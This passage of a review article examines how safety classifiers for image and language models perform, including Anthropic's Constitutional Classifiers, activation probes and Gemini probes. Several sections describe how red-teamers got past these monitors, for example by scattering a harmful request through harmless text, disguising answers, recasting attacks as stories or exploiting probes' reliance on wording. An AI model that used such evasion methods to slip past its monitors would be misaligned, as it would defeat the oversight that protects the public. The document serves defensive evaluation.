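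CSTI collects these summaries at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, so a layer with 1,000 channels would give 6,000 numbers. A standard statistical method compresses them to 128, and the risk score is a weighted sum of those plus a constant. Li and colleagues fitted separate weights for each generator and each type of harm, using 144 examples of the harm and 256 harmless ones. They used no prompts designed to evade filters.

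CSTI sets its threshold using another 200 harmless prompts. For each new input, it counts how many of the 200 scored at least as high, adds 1 and divides by 201. It stops generation if the result is 0.075 or less, which means at most 14 of the harmless prompts scored at least as high. If future harmless prompts resemble those 200, this rule stops no more than 7.5% of them on average.

### What CSTI catches

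For the main comparison, Li and colleagues instead set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 300 harmless test prompts. The table shows the average share of unsafe inputs each detector caught across collections of nudity and violence prompts. IGD is the 2025 detector that reads predicted noise. The last column gives the reduction in running time when CSTI stops generating a picture at step 15.

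| Generator | CSTI | IGD | Wukong | Best prompt filter | Time saved by CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.4 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| SD1.5 | 94.8% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 40.3% | 70.2% |
| SDXL | 94.8% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 42.0% | 71.7% |
| SD3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 42.8% | 61.4% |
| Z-Image | 95.8% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 41.2% | 62.2% |

The prompt filters were a small text classifier and two systems from 2024, so a current language model might do much better on the same prompts. CSTI's results also varied between prompt collections. With SD3.5 Medium, it caught 78% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

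CSTI caught 88.4% of nudity inputs and 85.2% of violence inputs using step 5 alone, at the same false-positive rate. It caught an average of 92.2% using step 15 alone and 94.5% using all three steps together.

They help more with false alarms. Under the rule based on 200 harmless prompts, detectors that used only step 5, 10 or 15 wrongly flagged 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4% of harmless prompts, while the combination wrongly flagged 4.2%. The three single-step rates are well above the 7.5% maximum that the rule should guarantee. The most likely explanation is that the harmless test prompts differed from the ones used to set the threshold. An operator would face the same problem whenever users' requests changed.

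Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones are harder to classify correctly. On 1,600 such prompts from the OVERT-mini collection, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% with SD1.4 and 8.3% with SD3.5 Medium, while Wukong flagged 20.4% and 18.2%. Li and colleagues had first adapted the trainable detectors with 200 prompts from the same collection, so an unadapted CSTI might do worse. They don't report how many unsafe inputs the adapted CSTI still caught, which matters because a detector can reduce its false alarms by flagging fewer inputs overall.

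### Unsafe prompts that give harmless pictures

All the figures for caught inputs count unsafe prompts, whether or not the finished picture would have been harmful. Li and colleagues chose this measure because they want to stop risky requests, even those that would have failed. They note that failed attacks can also lower picture quality.

Unsafe prompts often don't produce unsafe pictures. *InGuard* reports how often pornographic prompts from several of the same collections produced a picture that an AI annotator flagged. Across five current generators, the rate was 3% to 16% for I2P, 1% to 26% for MMA-Diffusion and 45% to 60% for Ring-A-Bell. Most of the I2P and MMA-Diffusion prompts therefore produced no picture that a filter on the finished image should block.

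Z-Image-Turbo produced harmful pictures for 16% of the I2P prompts, so a perfect image filter would block 16 of every 100 pictures and pass 84. CSTI's scoring treats all 100 as unsafe, so under it that filter would have caught only 16%. CSTI caught 96% of I2P's nudity prompts with the related model Z-Image. Comparing those two figures would not show which system is better at detecting harmful pictures, because the filter judges the picture, while CSTI is scored on whether it flags the prompt.

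CSTI subtracts the run without a prompt to isolate what the prompt contributes, so its result largely reflects the request as the generator interpreted it. This is useful when a disguised request gets past a text filter but the generator still interprets it correctly. It is less obviously useful when a harmless prompt produces an unsafe picture because of an unlucky starting noise, and Li and colleagues didn't test such cases separately.

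CSTI's main comparison includes three prompt filters and three in-generation detectors but no filter on finished images, so it can't support the critics' claim that checking earlier in generation catches more than an output filter does.

### More harm caught, or only time saved

InGuard comes closest to a direct comparison. It first classifies the prompt and, if the prompt is risky, alters the generator's internal representation of it, so that the user may get a safe picture instead of a refusal. Partway through denoising, a detector checks the generator's estimate of the finished picture. Across five generators, 97.9% to 98.8% of outcomes were safe, which matched or exceeded the rate for a conventional system that filters both the prompt and the finished image.

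That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show that the early detector did better than the late one. *InGuard* claims only that the early detector performs nearly as well as a classifier run on finished images. The detector avoided 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps on the images it stopped. *InGuard* presents this as a saving in computation at almost equal accuracy, and FlowGuard's rising scores and the way Wukong's developers labelled their images fit that interpretation.

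An early detector catches more than a prompt filter because it can use the generator's interpretation of the prompt and the effect of the starting noise. Its only demonstrated advantage so far over a filter on the finished image is speed. It could do better in practice if the available image filters are poor. For example, some image filters make more mistakes on painted versions of unsafe photographs than on the originals, and a detector that relies on layout might not. But none of these studies tested its detector on the same scenes in different styles.

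A time saving of, say, 70% also applies only to pictures that the detector stops, so the overall saving is smaller. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false-positive rate. It stops about 9 or 10 unsafe pictures and about 50 harmless ones. Most of the computing time saved comes from interrupting people who did nothing wrong and will probably try again, which uses more computing time. Stopping only the unsafe pictures would reduce total computing time by less than 1%.

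An operator might set the early threshold so high that the detector stops only the clearest cases, and leave the rest to a filter on the finished image. This might work better than letting every flagged picture finish and then filtering it, which would give up the benefit of stopping early. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many unsafe pictures the detector would still catch at a false-positive rate of perhaps one in a thousand. Li and colleagues' test used only 300 harmless prompts, too few to measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm would already amount to one in 300.

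## Red-team and production comparisons of output, exchange and activation classifiers

Few of the image studies compared an early detector with a filter on the finished picture. There is more evidence for text, because Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers around its Claude models several times and paid people to try to break each version. Some versions check the prompt and the answer separately, some check them together, and some also use the model's hidden states.

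### Separate classifiers for prompt and answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the original design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The design is named after its constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The constitution allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Language models wrote training examples for each category, and the researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, which should make the classifiers less dependent on wording. One classifier read the prompt. A second, streaming classifier read only the answer and scored it at every token.

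The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part, according to Anthropic's online summary. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

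That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bounty programme for these classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then found two weaknesses in the design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the prompt classifier didn't block it. Others had the model disguise its answer. Some of these answers made sense only alongside the prompt, so a filter that read only the answer couldn't reliably catch them.

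Evading the classifiers also made the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. One attack lowered its score to 32.3%, but another lowered it only to 49%. An attacker who keeps searching may therefore find a method that lowers performance even less.

### Reading both sides together

The new design replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It evaluates the prompt first. While the model writes, it evaluates the growing answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time, and it can stop the answer at any point. The researchers gave the existing prompt classifier the answer as additional input instead of training a new classifier.

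They measured failure by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 of these in about 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours to find on average, by the attackers' own estimates. One of the 2 against the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

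Part of this improvement may come from using a larger model rather than from including the prompt. The older system checked answers with a model smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5, whereas the new one used Haiku 3.5 itself and therefore cost 50% more to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report the obvious control, an output-only classifier of the same size as the new one, run on the same recorded attacks.

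### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

To reduce computation, they split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which either blocks or allows them. A false alarm in the first stage adds some computing time but doesn't by itself block the exchange, so the first stage can use little compute and have a high false-alarm rate.

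Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small one used about a third as much and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that, so a lighter method would save the most there. A probe uses almost no compute. With a probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the saving the researchers measured.

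### How the probe works

At each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the model and joins them into one long list, *ψₜ*. It then estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

*pₜ* = *σ*(*W* · *ψₜ* + *b*)

*W* contains one learned weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The weighted sum inside the brackets is a logit, *zₜ*, which the function *σ* converts to a probability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for the open model Gemma 3 27B. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

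To keep one stray score from raising a false alarm, the researchers average the logits of the latest 16 tokens during training:

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 12 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3, or about a 5% probability of harm. The first token alone would have looked almost certainly harmful. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window and requires storing only one number.

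The other problem is that the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, but only one might go on to give dangerous instructions. If every position counted equally in training, the probe would do best by giving the paragraph a 50% chance of harm in both cases. A monitor that raised its score there would bring many innocent exchanges close to being blocked.

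The solution is to weight each position by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄ₛ*/*τ*)

The sum runs over all positions in the exchange, and *τ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. In a harmful exchange with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The probe is therefore barely penalised for scoring the first two positions as harmless, provided it scores the third as harmful. If the exchange was harmless, the same weights put nearly the whole penalty on the false alarm at the third position, which is reasonable because one alarm is enough to interrupt a user.

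This choice matters for the critics' argument about timing. Sharma and colleagues had trained their streaming classifier to predict the final label from every partial answer. For the shared paragraph, the correct prediction is 50%. The newer probe gives up some of this ability to predict harm early in order to reduce false alarms. Although it reads the model's internal state, it isn't trained to react before harmful content appears.

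### Why the probe and the classifier make different mistakes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared several classifiers on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A probe that read the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one a third of that size. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so the comparison makes it look slightly better than it is.

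Averaging the probe's logit with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the two separate classifiers, even though that pair uses more compute. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the researchers infer that the probe detects signals the others miss.

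They don't identify those signals, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. The two separate classifiers are both language models that interpret the text from scratch, so a misleading passage may fool both. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations that a larger model computes while producing the answer. When it fails, it will often fail on different attacks from the ones that fool the classifiers.

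Averaging two scores helps more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors are random and equal in size, averaging reduces the error variance by only 5% at a correlation of 0.9, but by 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

The final system combines the scores as follows:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the weighted sum is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, and the system blocks the exchange only if the threshold is below 0.75. The exact weights matter little, since equal weights did almost as well on the recorded attacks.

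The classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags. If an attack keeps the probe's score low, the classifier never runs on it, so it doesn't help that the two make different mistakes.

### How strong the red-team evidence is

The table compares the four systems. The intervals, which are not in the paper, assume that failures are independent rare events, so their count follows a Poisson distribution.

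| What the system reads | Model it guards | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer separately | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Both together | Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Both together, in two stages | Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
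| Hidden states, then both together | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The failure rate falls by almost three quarters from the first row to the last, but the last row is based on a single failure. One observed failure is consistent with a true average of about 0.025 to 5.6 failures in that many queries, and the resulting interval overlaps most of the interval for the oldest system. If the two systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time.

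Pooling the rows gives somewhat stronger evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. The three systems that do this had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the system that reads them separately. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction between 4% and 5% of the time. The counts provide almost no evidence about whether the probe adds robustness. The two exchange systems without a probe had 7 failures in 795,000 queries. At that rate, the final system, which has the probe, would be expected to have 1.7 failures in its 198,000 queries, so the one it had is an ordinary result.

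The conditions also changed between rows. From the two-stage system onwards, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers the old questions with their scoring guides. The higher rewards and practice material should have made the later systems look worse. Answers to the new questions may have been easier or harder to extract, and the guarded models differ in how readily they refuse on their own. The researchers think the choice of model matters little, because earlier work found that the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. One skilled attacker can find several failures, so the failures are not fully independent and the true intervals are probably wider.

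Bounty hunters are also not the strongest attackers. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since reported a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier.

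In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human bounty hunters on eight questions for each of three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic doesn't say how many questions any single attack covered, so these results can't be added to the count of universal jailbreaks. But they make the hours of human effort behind the January figures much less reassuring.

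A universal jailbreak is a demanding standard, and narrower failures can have consequences. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos and described the jailbreak that prompted a recent US government response as potentially narrow.

### What a month of production traffic showed

The researchers ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It ran in shadow mode, scoring real exchanges without blocking any, and flagged 0.05% of them.

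Anthropic describes the final system's 0.050% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which is correct when measured from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Anthropic's later version of the old design, which refused 0.073% in the table, is a fairer baseline. From there, the drop is about a third, and both exchange systems without a probe refused less than the final system. An operator can move these rates by changing a threshold, so the differences between 0.036% and 0.050% are a weak basis for comparing the systems.

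Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The paper describes it as the share of all production queries that the system flagged, and doesn't report how many were harmful. If real attempts to obtain weapons information are much rarer than one in 2,000, nearly all the flags must be false alarms, but the published figures don't show how common such attempts are.

The probe clearly reduced the computing needed for classification. The final system uses 3.5% as much as the old pair of classifiers, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

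### Hidden states against text, with the same prompt

A comparison between an output filter and a system that reads both the prompt and the hidden states can't show whether the prompt or the hidden states made the difference. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by giving every classifier only the prompt. Some of the classifiers were separate language models that read the text, while others reused computations from the large model that was about to answer it.

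The classifiers were trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and compared by how many harmful prompts each caught at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The best probe did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much, for perhaps 4% of the compute. The strongest classifier was a full copy of the main model, retrained to classify the text.

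When the classifiers had equal access to the prompt, using hidden states produced a good classifier with little computing power. As expected, it didn't beat a text classifier with enough computing power, because hidden states are calculated from the text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about another method that reads hidden states, and describes its advantage as "cost, not a ceiling on accuracy".

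Besides saving compute, using the strongest classifier only on prompts that a smaller-compute classifier had flagged sometimes worked slightly better than using it on everything. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the two classifiers making uncorrelated errors, since the first had already removed some prompts that would have triggered false alarms in the second. They warn that the benefit might disappear under attack, because their test prompts came from people who were attacking other systems and didn't know that these classifiers existed.

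### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard for any classifier to identify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

The probes' main difficulty was with long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 1,000 form a harmful passage with a score of 5 and the rest are harmless code with a score of −1. The average is −0.993, close to the −1 of a harmless prompt. Taking the highest single score instead would find the passage, but any of the 900,000 tokens could produce a stray high score. Two probes that used the highest score flagged 44% and 82% of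 harmless long prompts.

The researchers selected a probe that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and then takes the highest average. The table compares it with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the prompt.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
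| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
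| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe and Gemini Flash receive the same prompts and have similar overall error rates, but they make different errors. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks, while Flash missed half as many of the attacks rewritten as stories. This supports combining them. When the probe classified the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error rate was lower than for either alone, although the error bars are wide.

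Changing the form of the request got more than four in ten attacks past Google's selected probe. This result is less favourable to Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. Some of the failures could come from the probe's reliance on wording, which needs separate tests. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

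The comparison may understate both Flash and the probes. Flash was given only instructions, so a version trained for the task might have done better. A simple probe on this model was far worse than the selected one, which suggests that better designs could still extract more from the same hidden states. The study also covers only prompts, so it can't show whether a probe would catch harm partway through an answer, and it gives no figures from Gemini's live traffic.

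### What developers disclose about deployed filters

Companies usually describe the layers of their safeguards without saying how much each layer catches. OpenAI's GPT-5 uses two tiers for biology, according to the system card that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote. A fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology, and one that needs more compute runs only if it is. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak, so the two systems would send different exchanges to the second stage. The Centre for the Governance of AI's survey *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring and control over who gets access as the two main safeguards at deployment.

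In 2025 Anthropic said that its monitoring included both real-time blocking and more powerful classifiers run offline afterwards, and that it exempted some users from blocking. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the two government institutes tested several versions of the classifiers before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

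*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer layers, which runs later than an output filter. Claude assesses the safety of the conversation after each response. This takes little compute because the model has kept its computations from the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not with human judges. A 1% false-positive rate would also be too high for blocking, since it is twenty times the share of traffic that the January system flagged. The method may be good enough for choosing conversations to review, and Anthropic's researchers say that since June it has revealed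 large-scale misuse that their other methods had missed.

Self-assessment reuses the model's internal computations, as a probe does, but it benefits from waiting until the response is complete. That result separates using internal computations from judging a response early, which the critics tend to treat as one idea.

Some misuse doesn't show in any single exchange. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic began a public beta of a system that looks for misuse spread over many requests. The system is meant for business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep, and the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

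Image products offer much less to compare. OpenAI doesn't separate the layers in its published figures for its newest image models, and Alibaba's researchers evaluated their early detector on test prompts rather than a product's traffic.

A filter also achieves its measured accuracy only while it is running. During the first red-teaming programme, Sharma and colleagues received what looked like a universal jailbreak and traced it to a software error that let up to 128 further tokens through after the classifier triggered. Constantin (2026) describes a much larger gap in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it revised the risk verdict it had published in February.

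## Whether classifiers on hidden states read meaning or wording

A probe may respond to a prompt's wording rather than its meaning, because it learns whatever best separates its training examples, and hidden states also carry information about grammar and vocabulary. Probes use very little compute, and Anthropic found that they make different mistakes from classifiers that read the text, but neither advantage shows that they respond to meaning.

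In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what probes had learned. They trained each probe on one public collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each. Its input was the hidden state at the prompt's last token, usually from the model's last layer. Accuracy on new prompts from the same collections was above 98% in every case.

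The probes' accuracy fell steeply on other datasets. The researchers trained probes on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, together with one of two sets of harmful questions, then tested the probes on AdvBench, which contains only harmful prompts. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes caught between 0.4% and 43% of these prompts, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

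Accuracy that far below chance suggests that the probes had learned a rule that works backwards on AdvBench. The rule may well have been based on sentence form. Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, while the two harmful training sets consist mostly of questions. A probe that flagged questions and passed commands would do very well in training and then miss nearly all of AdvBench. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but their later experiments support it.

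### From "bomb" to "bread"

They first tested a classifier that counts words and short phrases and has no access to hidden states. On familiar data it was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. This shows that vocabulary is enough to solve the task, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on vocabulary.

In the next experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts as harmless ones of the same length and structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that relied on either the prompt's meaning or words like "bomb" would classify the new prompts as harmless. But accuracy on them was between 8% and 37%, so the probes still flagged most of them as harmful. This suggests that the probes were responding to the sentence pattern.

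To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless versions. "How to make a bread" might become "What steps go into baking bread?" Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The table shows the share of prompts the probes flagged in the two collections that went through both changes.

| | Original sentence pattern | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Nearly all | Not tested |
| Harmless content | 64–79% | 0–17% |

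The bottom row shows that the probes depended heavily on phrasing. The empty cell leaves out how they handled harmful prompts after rephrasing. If the probes let those prompts through, they were responding almost entirely to phrasing. If they still flagged them, they were also using the content, and the false alarms on "bread" would show an additional weakness.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words such as "kill". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The researchers attribute this to the alarming words, but many of the prompts also share a pattern with harmful questions ("How can I ..."), so both probably contribute.

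When the researchers directly asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct, including on AdvBench. So these models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the probes had failed to detect this distinction.

### The training data as the cause

Wang and colleagues conclude that probing itself is prone to learning superficial patterns. The failures remained when they tried other types of classifier and other layers. But the layer check also supports a narrower conclusion, that probes learned superficial patterns because those were enough for the task they were trained on. At a model's first layer, where it has barely begun to process the prompt, probes were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, so the task didn't require a probe at any layer to learn anything deeper.

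More varied training data makes a large difference. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 collections containing about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Fomin trained a probe on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. When AdvBench was left out, a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of the AdvBench prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same layer of the same model had caught 15% and 42%. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the hidden states were much the same, so most of the improvement probably came from the training data.

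Variety didn't solve the problem, however. The same probe caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another collection. Across all collections, its AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from collections used in training and 0.912 when they didn't. For the other three models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

Fomin attributes the gap to probes partly learning to recognise where a prompt comes from. Six of the collections contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying one of these collections reveals whether the prompt is malicious. A separate classifier identified the source from the hidden states 89% of the time. But removing the directions that best identified the source made detection slightly worse, which suggests that they overlap with the directions that indicate harm. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

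At similar false-alarm rates, Fomin's probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 29%. On plain harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built for, the probe caught 65% and Llama Guard caught 97%. Much of the difference between a probe and a text classifier may therefore come from what each was trained to detect.

### Prompts whose words don't give the answer away

A probe's high score is weak evidence that it reads meaning rather than wording if a classifier without access to hidden states scores as well. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 99% for its probes on one benchmark and concludes that hidden states contain safety information in a simple form. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats a classifier trained on the text. *ObserverBench*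 (2026) describes dropping a safety test because a word-count classifier and a probe both solved it.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) makes the comparison harder with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but only one asks for something harmful. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful prompts, and applied the probes to the pairs without further adjustment.

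The AUROC was at least 0.996 for all five models on the original task, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, so in practice they were detecting the topic. Other probes trained on the same data blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

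Two text-only classifiers did worse, with their AUROC falling from about 0.98 to 0.54 and 0.57, barely above chance. The probes had therefore learned something beyond word counts. Within a pair, the probes scored the harmful request higher 83% to 93% of the time. But scores from different pairs overlapped so much that even a threshold chosen on other pairs gave an average error of 23% to 33%.

When Schwarz trained new probes on the pairs themselves, the AUROC on unseen pairs rose to at least 0.98. This is consistent with the training data having been the problem. It doesn't prove that the new probes read meaning, because text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs reached 0.95. Language models had drafted the requests, and some difference in wording between the harmful and harmless ones evidently remained.

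Schwarz's original probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 40% to 80% in Wang and colleagues' test. The training prompts may also explain this difference. All of Schwarz's harmful training examples were commands, so a probe that relied partly on form would tend to classify questions as harmless. A false-alarm rate from a single collection can therefore be misleading whether it is low or high.

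Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful and harmless halves use the same alarming words. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's on types of prompt left out of training, and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming.

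Thresholds transferred even less well between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. The probes transferred much better between related models. When Tsatsos trained them on base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those, AUROC on XSTest fell by at most 0.011.

A probe and a word-count classifier can have the same average score but perform very differently on individual datasets. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* fitted a simple probe on ten datasets, tested it on an eleventh, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set. The probe's average AUROC was 0.728, the same as the word-count classifier's. The probe did better on cases about legal and company rules (0.783 versus 0.523) but worse on questions about law (0.549 versus 0.865).

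### Other languages

A probe that has learned meaning should still work after the prompts are translated. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC stayed above 0.97 in every language when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. When they were XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones, the AUROC was 0.99 in French and Spanish but 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic. A second model gave similar results.

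Poor translation probably explains part of the drop, especially for Amharic, but not all of it. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were of similar measured quality, and the probe still scored 0.96 in Arabic and 0.98 in Vietnamese. The high scores should also be read with caution, because the test prompts were translations of the training prompts. These scores show that the probe could recognise a familiar request in French, which is easier than judging a new one.

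### A probe that beat its text-only control

The most direct reply to Wang and colleagues is Sandoval and Topcu's *Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026). Their probes predict whether a guard model's verdict on a prompt and answer is wrong under the operator's own policy, rather than whether the prompt is harmful. They trained one probe for "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing harm, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something harmless. Both probes read the guard's hidden state. The system reverses a verdict if the estimated chance that it is correct falls below one half.

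The researchers tested three guard models on two datasets. Across the six combinations, the probes corrected between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the guard had passed. They then trained text-only classifiers on the same items with the same procedure, using counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences. These classifiers corrected between 7% and 56%, and trailed the probes by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination.

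This is good evidence that the probes used more than vocabulary. The different target probably helped, because a guard tends to get the cases with obvious words right, and its remaining errors are harder to find by counting words. But the training and test items came from the same datasets, whereas the worst failures in Wang and colleagues' study appeared on new datasets. A word-count classifier is also a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that a probe beats a good language model reading the same text.

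The corrections also depend on whose judgment defines the policy. GPT-5-Nano supplied the labels for training and for the main test. On one dataset, correction lowered WildGuard's agreement with human labels from 98.7% to 95.7%.

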